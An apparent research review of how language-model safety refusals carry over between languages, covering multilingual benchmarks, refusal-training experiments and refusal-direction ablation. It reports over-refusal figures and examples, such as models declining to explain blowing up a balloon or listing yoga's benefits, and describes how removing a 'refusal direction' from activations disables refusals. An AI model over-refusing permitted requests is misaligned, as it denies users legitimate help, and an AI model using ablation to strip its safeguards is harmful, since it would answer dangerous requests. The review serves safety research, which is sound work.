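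How reliably a model refuses is clearly separate from which language it replies in. When asked in Latvian, gpt-oss-20B rarely replied in Latvian and rarely gave harmful answers, while Llama 3.1 8B nearly always replied in Latvian and gave harmful answers to about a third of requests. Judging multilingual safety by fluency in the user's language would therefore rank these two models in the wrong order.

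### The same requests in 60 languages

MSafeTemp avoids RefusEU's main weakness because all its languages start from the same requests. For their October 2026 evaluation, Neuwinger and colleagues took 200 English requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing safeguards. A language model replaced the harmful phrases in each request with placeholders, translated the resulting template, and filled the placeholders with new harmful phrases in the target language.

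A translated request can therefore differ from the original in its harmful phrases as well as its language. The English templates went through the same process without the translation step, so they are a better baseline than the original requests. The table's first three columns give the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer. The last column gives over-refusal on the harmless counterparts, across all languages.

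| Model | Original English | English templates | Translated templates | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

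Olmo 3.1 gave no harmful answers to the original requests and almost none to the English templates, but its rate of harmful answers rose to 13.7% after translation. Nearly all of this increase must come from the change of language rather than the new phrases. Tested only in English, Olmo would have seemed as safe as gpt-oss.

Llama 3.3 shows the opposite pattern, with its rate falling from 13.0% to 5.3%. More than half of that fall came from the rewriting, before any translation, and the 13.0% figure is based on only 200 answers. But the direction also held when Neuwinger and colleagues applied the same process to 500 requests from another collection, WildGuardMix. Most of these requests use elaborate scenarios to get around refusals. Llama 3.3 gave harmful answers to 11.9% of the English templates and 5.6% of the translated ones. Olmo's rate again rose outside English, from 4.1% to 10.7%.

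gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3.5 averaged below 1% on both sets. The judge that labelled the answers belongs to the same model family as gpt-oss and may be lenient towards it, but RefusEU used different judges and also found very few harmful answers. The average does hide some weaker languages. gpt-oss reached 2.3% in Amharic and 3.1% in Zulu.

### Harmful answers and over-refusal together

A model that gives more harmful answers in one language may be worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in that language, or it may refuse fewer requests of every kind. Comparing its responses to the harmless counterparts helps separate these explanations. The table compares two models on the HarmBench set, using the English templates for English.

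| Language | Olmo 3.1: harmful answers | Olmo 3.1: over-refusal | Llama 3.3: harmful answers | Llama 3.3: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2 | 11.7 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| French | 2.4 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 9.6 |
| Dutch | 6.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 27.8 |
| Estonian | 20.4 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 19.8 |
| Japanese | 9.7 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 0.7 |
| Bengali | 25.1 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 1.2 |
| Yoruba | 16.8 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 0.3 |
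| Amharic | 7.8 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 |

Llama 3.3 tends to refuse more harmless requests in languages where it gives fewer harmful answers. It refused fewer than 5% of harmless requests in the nine languages where it gave harmful answers to at least 10% of requests, but between 11% and 28% in the six languages where it gave harmful answers to at most 1%. Much of the difference between languages therefore seems to be in how readily Llama 3.3 refuses. It looks safer in Dutch than in English partly because it refuses far more harmless requests in Dutch.

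Llama 3.3 surely understands English at least as well as Dutch, so poor comprehension can't explain why it refuses less in English. This is evidence against pure concept transfer in this model, though it could still use one concept of harm across languages with a different threshold for refusing in each.

Olmo also refused fewer harmless requests in many of the languages where it gave more harmful answers. In Bengali it refused 1.5% of harmless requests, compared with 11.7% in English. This drop suggests that whatever triggers refusals in English is weaker in Bengali. If Olmo had refused at the same overall rate but been worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, it would have refused more harmless requests. The trigger could be a concept of harm that is weaker in Bengali, or a surface cue that mostly fails outside English.

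The Amharic figures are harder to interpret. Olmo gave far fewer harmful answers in Amharic than in Bengali, but it also refused almost no harmless requests. The HarmBench scores include garbled and repetitive answers, which usually count as harmless, so Olmo may write Amharic too badly to give useful answers.

gpt-oss's high over-refusal also varied by language. It refused 36% of harmless requests in English, 28% in Latvian and 17% in Amharic. Since it let through most of the harmless Latvian requests and gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the harmful ones, its stock English refusal can't be indiscriminate.

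The over-refusal rates depend on the accuracy of the "harmless" labels. In 300 judgments across 11 languages, human raters agreed with only 65% of these labels, called 19% wrong and were unsure about another 12%. The doubtful requests could account for all of gpt-oss's refusals on the HarmBench set. But Qwen3.5 refused only 3.5% of the same requests while giving equally few harmful answers, so a model can be much less cautious without becoming less safe on harmful requests. On the WildGuardMix set, gpt-oss refused 45% and Qwen3.5 refused 17%. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than the absolute rates.

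### How much depends on the harmful phrase

Neuwinger and colleagues filled each template with about five different harmful phrases, so they could see what happened when only the phrase changed and the language stayed the same. Olmo gave harmful answers to every version of just 1.4% of the HarmBench templates. For another 33.4%, it gave harmful answers to some versions but not others, and these templates accounted for 89% of its harmful answers.

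Whether a model refuses in a given language often depends on which drug, weapon or target the request names. The model may be reacting to familiar words, or it may be responding sensibly to meaning, because some requests are more serious than others and a model can't recognise the danger of a substance under a name it has never encountered.

In 12 languages, Neuwinger and colleagues compared requests that named something from the local culture, such as a local extremist group, with requests that used a generic phrase in the same template. Olmo gave harmful answers to 13.3% of the local versions and 14.0% of the generic ones. But of the underlying requests that got a harmful answer in at least one version, fewer than half got one in both. Some of that mismatch would probably appear between any two sets of phrases. Still, a test set made only by translating English requests would miss many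 of these failures.

### What a developer reports about its own models

The open models in these studies are weaker than the best commercial ones. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the system card (a developer's report on its own tests) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from April 2026. The model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that violated Anthropic's rules, with little difference between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. It refused 0.06% of harmless requests.

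Topic made much more difference than language. The model failed on more than a quarter of requests about illegal and controlled substances, and this category accounts for almost all of its shortfall compared with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The results are encouraging for the seven languages, but all seven have many speakers and more online text than Yoruba. A response can also be harmless without being a refusal.

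Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes over-refusal as very low. Anthropic calls the standard safety results for the later Mythos 5.1 mixed compared with Mythos 5. Overall assessments like these could easily hide a gap in a language that makes up a small part of the tests.

### Why the same refusal can have different causes

These results do not show why a model refused. When gpt-oss answers a harmful Latvian request with its stock English sentence, it may be responding to the meaning of the whole request or only to one word in it. A refusal in good Latvian is no easier to interpret, because the model may have memorised a Latvian translation of the stock sentence. A model trained on a dataset like RefusEU, which contains thousands of refusals in each language, could learn a separate stock phrase for every language.

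A Latvian refusal counts as transfer only if the model did not learn to refuse from Latvian examples. For most released models, outsiders do not know which languages the developers used in safety training. Qwen3.5 may do well in so many languages because a concept of harm carries over between them, because its developers trained it to refuse in each one, or for both reasons. The developers of Olmo and Apertus publish their training data, so researchers could at least count the refusals in each language there.

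## Training refusals in one language and testing in others

Researchers who do the safety training themselves know which languages the refusal examples were in. They can train a model on refusals in one language, then test it with harmful requests in other languages.

Two early studies, both from 2024, had mixed results. Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 on translated preference data. Examples in high-resource languages made the model safer, but examples in low-resource languages helped little, which they attributed to weak pretraining in those languages. Li, Yong and Bach, in *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used only English pairs, in which the preferred answer continued a text without toxic language. In mGPT, a small multilingual model, the rate of toxic continuations fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. The training data contained no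 refusal sentences, so transfer of a stock phrase can't explain the result. But avoiding toxic language is probably easier than judging whether a request is dangerous.

### The RefusEU training experiment

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran a larger experiment with actual refusals. They started from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose refusals other developers had disabled by removing a refusal direction. They then retrained both on RefusEU pairs with direct preference optimization. The training data was in English only, in six high-resource languages, in every language except English, or split equally among all 12 languages.

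The table gives averages over the 12 test languages, in percent. These averages are calculated from the figures for individual languages because some of the printed averages don't match those figures.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B: harmful answers | 8B: answers in user's language | 70B: harmful answers | 70B: answers in user's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals disabled) | 0 | 59.4 | 90.9 | 67.9 | 99.9 |
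| English only | 2,889 | 2.5 | 68.2 | 5.1 | 99.9 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 80.9 | 2.9 | 99.9 |
| All but English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 70.1 | 2.0 | 99.9 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5 | 68.5 | 0.5 | 98.7 |
| *Ordinary Llama 3.1, for comparison* | | 10.3 | 99.8 | 3.0 | 100.0 |

Training on English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in both models. In the 8B model, it worked slightly better than training on examples in all 12 languages. By Krasnodębska and colleagues' own figures, the balanced data gave the lowest rates of harmful answers only in the 70B model, though they write that it did so in both. Their conclusion that English-only training is not enough is also based mainly on the 70B model, which still gave harmful answers to 13.5% of requests in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian after that training.

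In the 70B comparison, the balanced set differs from the English one in both languages and size. It has 12 times as many pairs, so more data of any kind might have helped in Slovenian. But the high-resource set, which is six times the size of the English one and contains no Slovenian, only reduced the Slovenian rate to 11.1%. The balanced set, which is twice the size of the high-resource set and includes Slovenian, reduced it to 1.5%. So examples in the language itself probably matter for this model, although each result seems to come from a single training run.

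The scoring is somewhat circular because the two safety classifiers that labelled the models' answers also chose the training pairs. The training may therefore have partly taught the models to write answers that these classifiers label safe. Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend running the same classifier on answers to harmless requests before and after training, to check whether the model's new style changes the classifier's labels. The RefusEU experiment did not include this check.

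### Safe answers in the wrong language

After English-only training, the 8B model had a low rate of harmful answers, but as a side effect it often stopped answering in the user's language. The table shows the change in nine languages, in percent.

| Language of the request | 8B: harmful answers | 8B: answers in that language | 70B: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 26.2 → 1.7 | 88.1 → 44.6 | 49.8 → 1.4 |
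| French | 49.7 → 4.3 | 97.9 → 95.1 | 55.1 → 0.4 |
| Spanish | 73.5 → 0.4 | 99.9 → 99.9 | 76.2 → 0.2 |
| Polish | 79.0 → 2.0 | 91.1 → 75.9 | 88.9 → 2.1 |
| Czech | 58.8 → 2.4 | 82.1 → 40.8 | 70.1 → 3.2 |
| Slovak | 62.1 → 3.6 | 73.8 → 23.4 | 72.1 → 13.5 |
| Slovenian | 58.2 → 2.1 | 87.1 → 43.7 | 73.3 → 19.8 |
| Lithuanian | 41.9 → 3.4 | 90.0 → 57.7 | 50.4 → 8.2 |
| Latvian | 53.9 → 6.2 | 82.4 → 53.2 | 57.3 → 7.5 |

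Krasnodębska and colleagues say language consistency drops by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, but their detailed figures show larger drops of 41 to 50 percentage points.

The German results are weak evidence that the 8B model learned an English refusal sentence and repeated it everywhere. After the retraining, 55.4% of its answers in the German test were not in German, and only 1.7% of all answers were harmful, so at least 53.7% were both safe and in some other language. But about 74% of the answers were already harmless before the retraining, so the answers in the wrong language may not have replaced any harmful ones.

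The Slovak results are more informative. The disabled model gave harmful answers to 62.1% of the Slovak requests, and after retraining 76.6% of the answers were not in Slovak. Even if these two groups of requests overlapped as little as possible, at least 35% of the requests must have gone from a harmful answer to a safe one that was not in Slovak. The same calculation gives at least 16% for Czech and 12% for Slovenian.

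These answers were probably in English, but Krasnodębska and colleagues don't say so. Some of the supposedly non-Slovak answers might have been in Czech, which would also explain why the disabled model scored so low in Slovak to begin with. A safe answer in English also isn't necessarily a refusal.

The Spanish results show that an English sentence can't be the whole explanation. The 8B model's harmful answers fell from 73.5% to 0.4%, and it still wrote 99.9% of its answers in Spanish. In Polish, at least 53% of the requests must have gone from a harmful answer to a safe one in Polish. The 70B model also almost always answered in the user's language. In Slovenian, its weakest language, at least 53% of the requests went from a harmful answer to a safe one in Slovenian, after training that contained no Slovenian. In these cases, a tendency to avoid harmful answers carried over. The wording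 must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from Slovenian or Spanish refusals that the model had learned before.

### One training language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately. Each run used 2,889 pairs, which avoids the problem of unequal amounts of data. The table shows their average results, in percent, for requests in the training language and in the 11 others.

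| Training language | Harmful: same language | Harmful: other 11 | In user's language: same language | In user's language: other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 2.7 | 100.0 | 65.3 |
| French | 1.1 | 3.7 | 95.6 | 45.3 |
| German | 1.2 | 6.2 | 17.0 | 46.2 |
| Polish | 3.4 | 8.6 | 76.9 | 60.4 |
| Czech | 1.2 | 8.9 | 46.1 | 59.9 |
| Spanish | 0.8 | 8.9 | 98.8 | 60.2 |
| Italian | 4.7 | 11.4 | 99.8 | 87.6 |
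| Slovenian | 1.6 | 11.6 | 74.6 | 62.3 |
| Slovak | 5.0 | 11.7 | 48.1 | 66.5 |
| Portuguese | 4.9 | 12.1 | 99.6 | 83.4 |
| Lithuanian | 5.0 | 16.0 | 57.1 | 42.4 |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 22.0 | 51.7 | 60.4 |

Training on English examples reduced harmful answers in other languages the most, and training on Latvian examples reduced them the least. In 7 of the 11 other languages, English examples worked better than examples in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, 6.2% of answers were harmful after English training, compared with 8.1% after Latvian training. The 8B model writes Latvian badly, so it may also have learned less from Latvian text.

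Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that refusals carry over better between related languages, but their results only partly support this. Training on Spanish left only about 2% harmful answers in Portuguese, and training on Portuguese did about the same for Spanish. Latvian and Lithuanian are also closely related, yet training on Latvian left 18.0% harmful answers in Lithuanian, compared with 3.4% after training on English. Training on Italian left 12.4% in Spanish, while training on French left 1.1%. The model's proficiency in the training language seems to matter at least as much as how closely the languages are related.

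Training on Latvian refusals cut the model's rate of harmful answers to English requests from 74.7% to 35.0%. The model answered 99.9% of these requests in English, whereas it should have refused them in Latvian if it were simply repeating the refusals from its training.

The German run is odder. All its preferred answers were in German, yet the share of German requests that the model answered in German fell from 88.1% to 17.0%. The training method makes this possible. Let Δ stand for the change in the log-probability of an answer since training began. For each pair, the method minimises

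−log σ(0.1 × [Δ(refusal) − Δ(harmful answer)]),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two changes counts. Training can therefore succeed by making the harmful German answer much less likely, even if the German refusal also becomes a little less likely. The probability then has to go to other answers, and an English refusal from earlier training would be an obvious candidate.

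However, the model did not always refuse when it switched languages. After Lithuanian-only training, it answered Polish requests in Polish only 5.4% of the time but gave harmful answers to 20.3% of them, so at least 14.9% of its answers were both harmful and in another language. The retraining seems to have disrupted the model's choice of language in general, so language consistency is a poor substitute for reading the refusals.

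### Reviving old refusals

The starting models had learned to refuse before other developers disabled their refusals. Removing a refusal direction does not necessarily erase the other abilities the models learned in that training, such as recognising harmful requests or wording a refusal in Spanish. A few thousand English examples might only have reconnected these abilities. In that case, the experiment shows how well the original safety training carried over between languages, but is much weaker evidence of what English examples can teach a model from scratch.

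This explanation fits the results well, including the English refusals after training on Latvian and how little data the retraining needed. But a newly learned concept of harm could also produce refusals in the user's language, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

The comparison between the 8B and 70B models is also weaker than it looks. Krasnodębska and colleagues call both starting models versions of Llama 3.1. But in *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*, the 8B model's developer, mlabonne, says it had a further round of preference training after its refusals were removed, to recover lost performance. In a separate list, mlabonne calls it a merge of Llama 3 models. So the two starting models differ in generation and history as well as size. The 70B run also used twice as many processors with the same batch size on each, so it probably made about half as many updates. Any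 of these differences could explain why one model changed language and the other didn't.

This also makes the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B an unreliable baseline, both here and in the earlier estimate of how many harmful answers its refusals prevent in Latvian.

Another weakness is that Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Because RefusEU rewards only refusals, nothing in the data discourages a model from refusing everything. They did score the models on 50 harmless writing tasks per language. In the six lower-resource languages, English-only training lowered the 8B model's average task-completion score from 2.05 to 1.14, where 1 is the worst possible. Refusals, answers in the wrong language and broken text could all have caused this drop. The scores may also contain a copying error, because for one run the fluency and task scores are identical in all six high-resource languages.

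Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public model made by training the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B on RefusEU. It gave harmful answers to 0.0% of requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 4.3% before that training, although RefusEU includes none of these languages. Either the refusals transferred very well or the model refuses nearly everything, and the comparison doesn't include the over-refusal rate for this model that would show which.

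Even harmless training data can change refusals in other languages. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that compliance with harmful requests rose as much as fourfold after such training, depending on the training and test languages. Some models shifted towards refusing too much instead. A change in Slovenian after English refusal training therefore does not prove that the model learned anything about harm from the refusals. A control run on harmless English examples would show how much of the change comes from training of any kind.

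### The refusal sentence and the explanation

If the stock sentence is what a model learns, removing it from the training examples should change what the model refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in English. They split each refusal into its opening sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the explanation that follows. Then they trained models on the sentence alone, the explanation alone, or both.

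They started from base models, which have had pretraining but no assistant training, so the new training had few existing refusals to revive. They trained each model on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. The table shows the percentages of compliance with harmful requests (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct) and over-refusal of harmless requests that sound harmful (XSTest and OKTest). Over-refusal here includes evasive and partial answers.

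| Model | Refusals in training | Compliance: AdvBench | Compliance: MaliciousInstruct | Over-refusal: XSTest | Over-refusal: OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sentence only | 3 | 2 | 52 | 56 |
| | Explanation only | 2 | 6 | 29 | 40 |
| | Both | 2 | 2 | 61 | 59 |
| Mistral 7B | Sentence only | 5 | 1 | 44 | 47 |
| | Explanation only | 4 | 6 | 25 | 23 |
| | Both | 1 | 0 | 51 | 45 |

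Training on the explanation alone caused far less over-refusal than training on the sentence, with or without the explanation. For example, a Llama model trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained only on explanations gave instructions. But the explanation-only models complied slightly more often with requests from MaliciousInstruct. On four harder test sets, where many requests are disguised, they did about as well as the models trained on both parts. Average compliance was 20% against 21% for Llama and 15% against 16% for Mistral. The sentence-only models did worst, at 25% for Llama and 27% for Mistral.

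Explanations also worked better when they named the problem. Kim and Kim compared explanations that mention the actual request, such as counterfeiting money, with generic ones that only call "this kind of behavior" illegal. For Llama, over-refusal on XSTest was 20% with the specific explanations and 34% with the generic ones. Compliance with harmful requests was one to three percentage points higher with the specific explanations.

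A fixed opening seems to cause much of the over-refusal, even when the opening isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 29% to 56%, close to the 61% produced by a single refusal sentence. With 15 differently worded refusal sentences instead of one, it was 45%. A repeated opening probably has this effect because the model can predict it from a few alarming words, whereas it has to take in more of the request to give a specific explanation.

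Their most direct test of this idea is less convincing. They added the refusal sentence only to training examples containing a particular word, then tested the model on 50 harmless requests containing that word. With "shoot", the share of requests the model answered properly fell from 88% to 72%. With "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in every model trained with the refusal sentence attached to a different word, so only 6 points of the drop, or three requests, were specific to "money".

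RefusEU's refusals have both parts. The instructions for writing them asked for a clear statement that the model can't help and an explanation of the danger. Most of the published examples open with an apology in the local language. Kim and Kim's results suggest that this format encourages surface triggers the most, so the retrained Llama models may well have over-refused. But Kim and Kim's main tests were all in English, so they don't show whether a model trained on explanations would refuse more accurately in Latvian, or whether removing the stock sentence would stop the 8B model from changing language.

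### Sixteen languages left out of training

Neuwinger and colleagues address two weaknesses of the RefusEU experiment in their MSafeTemp training runs. They train on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and they start some of the runs from a base model. The full dataset has about 208,000 refusals and 201,000 answers to harmless requests, with 1.85 million general instructions mixed in. Many of the harmless requests share a template with a harmful one, so the model can't learn to refuse from the template alone, though it could still react to the harmful phrase.

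After supervised fine-tuning on this mix, the models were trained on preference pairs built mainly from their own answers. For Apertus, 91% of these pairs taught the model to answer harmless requests. The safety examples covered 44 languages, and the tests used HarmBench requests in 60, so 16 languages appeared only in the tests. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after both stages of training, and over-refusal in the 16 languages, averaged from the figures for each language.

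| Model | Harmful answers: 43 trained languages (without English) | Harmful answers: 16 left-out languages | Over-refusal: 16 left-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 | 6.9 → 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 | 4.0 → 6.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 | 2.3 → 14.1 |

Apertus and Llama improved almost as much in the languages left out of safety training as in the trained ones. Apertus is the clearest case, because its harmful answers fell by about four-fifths in the left-out languages and its over-refusal also fell slightly. A general increase in refusals can't explain this, since Apertus got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Olmo's result is much weaker evidence, because it also refused six times as many harmless requests as before. Some of the over-refusal rates are based on few usable answers, and they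 depend on the doubtful "harmless" labels discussed earlier.

Several of the left-out languages are very close to trained ones. Bosnian is nearly the same as Croatian and Serbian, and Galician is close to Portuguese, so the models could recognise many of the same words. Basque and Georgian have no relatives among the trained languages.

| Left-out language | Apertus: harmful answers | Llama: harmful answers | Olmo: harmful answers |
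|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | 10.1 → 0.9 | 20.1 → 1.7 | 31.0 → 1.5 |
| Galician | 11.7 → 0.8 | 14.0 → 0.8 | 14.6 → 2.2 |
| Basque | 13.7 → 1.7 | 29.2 → 1.5 | 15.0 → 4.0 |
| Georgian | 13.7 → 1.3 | 21.3 → 2.2 | 6.3 → 1.9 |
| Hausa | 11.1 → 6.9 | 8.7 → 3.6 | 19.4 → 6.0 |
| Zulu | 12.4 → 9.7 | 26.9 → 6.4 | 16.7 → 3.2 |

Shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because harmful answers fell sharply in Basque and Georgian. But Apertus improved much less in Hausa and Zulu. Without those two, its average rate of harmful answers in the left-out languages would be 1.4%, close to the 1.1% in the trained ones. Its rates in Yoruba and Swahili, which were in the training data, fell to 1.2% and 1.4%. Examples in the language itself therefore still seem to make a big difference for some low-resource languages, but they don't always reduce harmful answers. Olmo's rate in Amharic, a training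 language, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, perhaps because it had previously written Amharic too badly to give a harmful answer.

All the models in these tables had earlier safety training, so revival is possible here too. The run from the Apertus base model makes revival less likely to be the main cause. After the same training, that model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests on average across the 59 non-English languages, almost the same as the 1.4% for the version with earlier safety training. Neuwinger and colleagues give no separate average for the base model's 16 left-out languages, but even if all its harmful answers had come in those languages, their average would be under 6%. The model refused 7.7% of harmless requests, so it was not refusing everything.

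This is good evidence that refusals can carry over to new languages even when the model has no earlier safety training to revive. But the training covered 44 languages, so the result is only weak evidence about training in English alone. Training on dozens of languages gives a model more pressure to rely on meaning, because no single set of words predicts a refusal in all of them. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), which aims training at components that languages share, also found that examples in high-resource languages worked less well alone than when mixed with examples in other languages. With high-resource examples alone, 23.4% of Qwen3 8B's answers on MultiJail, a multilingual test set, were still harmful.

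The results for the left-out languages count only harmful answers and over-refusals. A safe answer to a Basque request could be a newly worded refusal in Basque or the same English sentence every time. The MSafeTemp run is therefore much better evidence about which requests the models refuse than about how they word their refusals.

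## Changing refusal by acting on a model's internal activity

Training experiments show that refusals can carry over to a new language, but not whether the retrained models use one mechanism for every language or a separate one for each. To test this, researchers compute a direction in the model's activations from requests in one language. They then add or remove that direction while the model answers requests in another language. If the refusals change, the two languages probably share part of the mechanism.

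### Computing a direction and testing it

The method for English refusals comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave 13 open chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the activations at many layers and at several tokens after the request. For each layer and token, the candidate direction r is a difference of means:

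r = (1/128) Σ x(harmful request) − (1/128) Σ x(harmless request),

where x is the activation for one request and each sum runs over all requests of that kind.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose two harmful requests have the activations (10, 5) and (4, 7), and two harmless ones have (4, 3) and (4, 1). The averages are (7, 6) and (4, 2), so r = (3, 4). Adding r to the harmless request at (4, 3) moves it to (7, 7), close to the harmful average.

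Removing the direction means subtracting the part of an activation that lies along r. Since r has length 5, a step of length 1 along it is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful request at (10, 5) lies 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 steps along r. Subtracting 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) leaves (4, −3), which has no part along r because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. The subtraction removes whatever the model stored along r without changing anything at right angles to it.

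By itself, r only describes a correlation. The harmful requests came from safety test sets and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, so the averages also reflect differences in topic and tone. But if removing r stops the model from refusing the same request, something in r was contributing to the refusal.

Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers had picked the layer and token where the direction affected refusals most and other behaviour least. The name "refusal direction" therefore refers to the direction's effect on refusals, and they acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

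Tests by Wang and colleagues show why researchers need to intervene on a direction to learn whether it affects refusal. Removing their chosen English direction from Llama 3.1 8B cut refusals from 99% to 2% and barely changed the model's score on a general knowledge test. They also tried removing two differences of means taken from other places in the network. Removing one left refusals at 100%, although it also separates the harmful average from the harmless one. Removing the other cut refusals to 55%, but the model's score on science questions fell from 52.4 to 32.8, so general damage may explain the drop in refusals.

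### One direction in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues translated the English requests into 13 other languages and tested each language with 572 harmful requests. In models from four families, removing the English direction sharply raised compliance in every language that the models had reliably refused in. In three models, directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests also raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other languages.

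Yoruba is a harder test because the models already rarely refused in it. Gemma 2 9B complied with about 58% of the harmful Yoruba requests. Removing the English direction raised this rate to 87%, and adding it lowered the rate to 28%. The drop to 28% is more informative because it shows that Gemma could have refused many of the Yoruba requests it normally answers. In most other languages, adding the direction lowered Gemma's compliance to 0%.

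These low rates do not show that the model became better at judging requests, because Wang and colleagues report the effect of adding the direction only for harmful ones. In English, adding such a direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so it may have done the same in Yoruba.

The high compliance rates after removal also include some harmless answers. In one Korean example, Gemma answered a request for a campaign mocking overweight people by writing one that encouraged people to feel good about their bodies. Wang and colleagues describe such cases as fairly rare.

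They explain the shared effect by the geometry of the directions. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were closest to parallel around layer 12. Yoruba was again an exception. A direction computed from Yoruba requests had little effect on most other languages, although it worked somewhat better in Gemma, which refused more often in Yoruba than the other two models did.

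### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

That study included only one clearly low-resource language, Yoruba, so it was unclear whether the weak direction found there was typical. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in one model, Qwen2.5 14B. Before its internal activity was changed, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

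These starting points make raw increases hard to compare. Compliance in Tajik can rise by only 8 percentage points, however strong the effect is. Ivanova therefore divides the increase by the room that was left for one:

corrected effect = (after − before) / (1 − before).

Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 0.247 to 0.998. The corrected effect, which is the share of the original refusals that disappeared, is (0.998 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247), or about 0.997. In Tajik, compliance rose only from 0.920 to 0.991, but the corrected effect is still 0.89.

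The table shows compliance in percent after removing each direction, with the corrected effect in brackets.

| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 (1.00) | 99.8 (1.00) | 97.7 (0.81) | 99.1 (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2 (0.93) | 95.5 (0.94) | 89.5 (0.13) | 96.5 (0.56) |
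| Bashkir | 5.9 (0.01) | 43.9 (0.25) | 72.2 (−1.30) | 84.6 (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2 (0.30) | 71.9 (0.63) | 88.6 (0.06) | 92.0 (0.00) |

Ivanova concludes that the English and Belarusian directions transfer broadly, while the Bashkir and Tajik ones have no reliable effect on any language. This fairly describes how the Bashkir and Tajik directions affected their own and each other's languages, but it understates their effect on Belarusian. Removing the Tajik direction raised Belarusian compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% (confidence interval 68% to 76%), which is unlikely to be noise. The Tajik direction seems to be a weak version of the others.

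The correction is also misleading when compliance falls. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir by about 16 points, and dividing that drop by the 12 points of room for an increase gives −1.30. The figure looks large only because the divisor is so small.

There are at least two possible reasons why these directions are weak. Wang and colleagues' procedure discards harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse, which would leave few examples to average in Tajik. The relevant signal may also be in a different layer. Ivanova compared the languages at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one. The Bashkir and English directions were most similar around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik and English directions around layers 20 to 25.

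Adding the English direction lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The last two effects, which Ivanova calls partial, are large given that the model refused only 8% to 12% of harmful requests in those languages without the intervention. Compliance fell by a little over half in both, much as it did for Yoruba in Gemma. Part of the mechanism for refusing therefore seems to be available even in languages where the model rarely refuses. This evidence comes from one model and machine-translated requests, which Ivanova checked through Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native speakers of Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik.

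### What a shared direction could contain

The shared directions are evidence that more than an English phrase carries over. Removing the English direction also disrupts German refusals that begin with "Ich", which shouldn't happen if that direction contained only the tendency to write "I'm sorry".

The direction could still carry a general signal to begin a refusal, which later layers turn into the stock refusal phrase of whatever language the model is writing in. That would be template transfer, even though the words differ.

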